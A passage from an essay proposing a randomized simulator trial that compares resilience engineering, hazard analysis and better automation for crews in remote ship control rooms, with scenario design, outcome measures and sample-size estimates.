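A trial that compared resilience engineering with doing nothing would prove little, because almost any company that spends time and money on its operators can expect some improvement. The framework should compete with other uses of the same budget. Researchers could start with identical simulated control rooms and assign crews to three groups at random:

- Hazard analysis: engineers use STPA and CRIOP to improve the room, and the crews train for the hazards they find.
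- Resilience engineering: the crews practise varied surprises, discuss ordinary shifts, follow a rule for calling help early and have a display of each ship's remaining options.
- Better automation: the money goes into software and safer ways of stopping, and the crews get standard training.

An outside team would write the test scenarios after the three groups had finished preparing, so that nobody could train for them. Some shifts would be quiet and some would include a familiar fault. Others would combine events that none of the groups had seen together, such as a sailing race, a weak data link and a second ship with a false position. In a few, the software would look wrong but be right, because the trial has to count harmful interventions as well as rescues.

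The main measure should be the share of scenarios in which every ship keeps a safe distance from other vessels and the seabed. Researchers should choose it before the trial begins, because they could easily find signs of resilience in almost any result afterwards. They would also record how long each ship waited for help, when operators called a colleague, how many hours of service the company lost and how tired the crews were. The people who score the recordings should not know which group a crew belongs to.

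The trial would have to be fairly large. Suppose crews with hazard analysis safely resolve 60 per cent of surprise scenarios, and the researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 75 per cent. They would need about 150 scenarios in each group if the results were independent. Results from the same crew tend to be alike, so with five scenarios per crew the number might be nearer 270, or 54 crews in each group. Several companies and maritime academies would probably have to share the work.

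Waiting for real accidents would take far longer. If one crossing in 10,000 ended in an accident and the framework halved that rate, researchers would need about 470,000 crossings in each group to detect the difference with the same confidence. A ship that makes 2,000 crossings a year would take 235 years to complete one group.

Simulators can't reproduce a year of uneventful nights, however, so the researchers should follow some of the crews into real control rooms and test them again after twelve months, with new surprises. By then the operators' skills may have faded, and their managers may have given each operator another ship.
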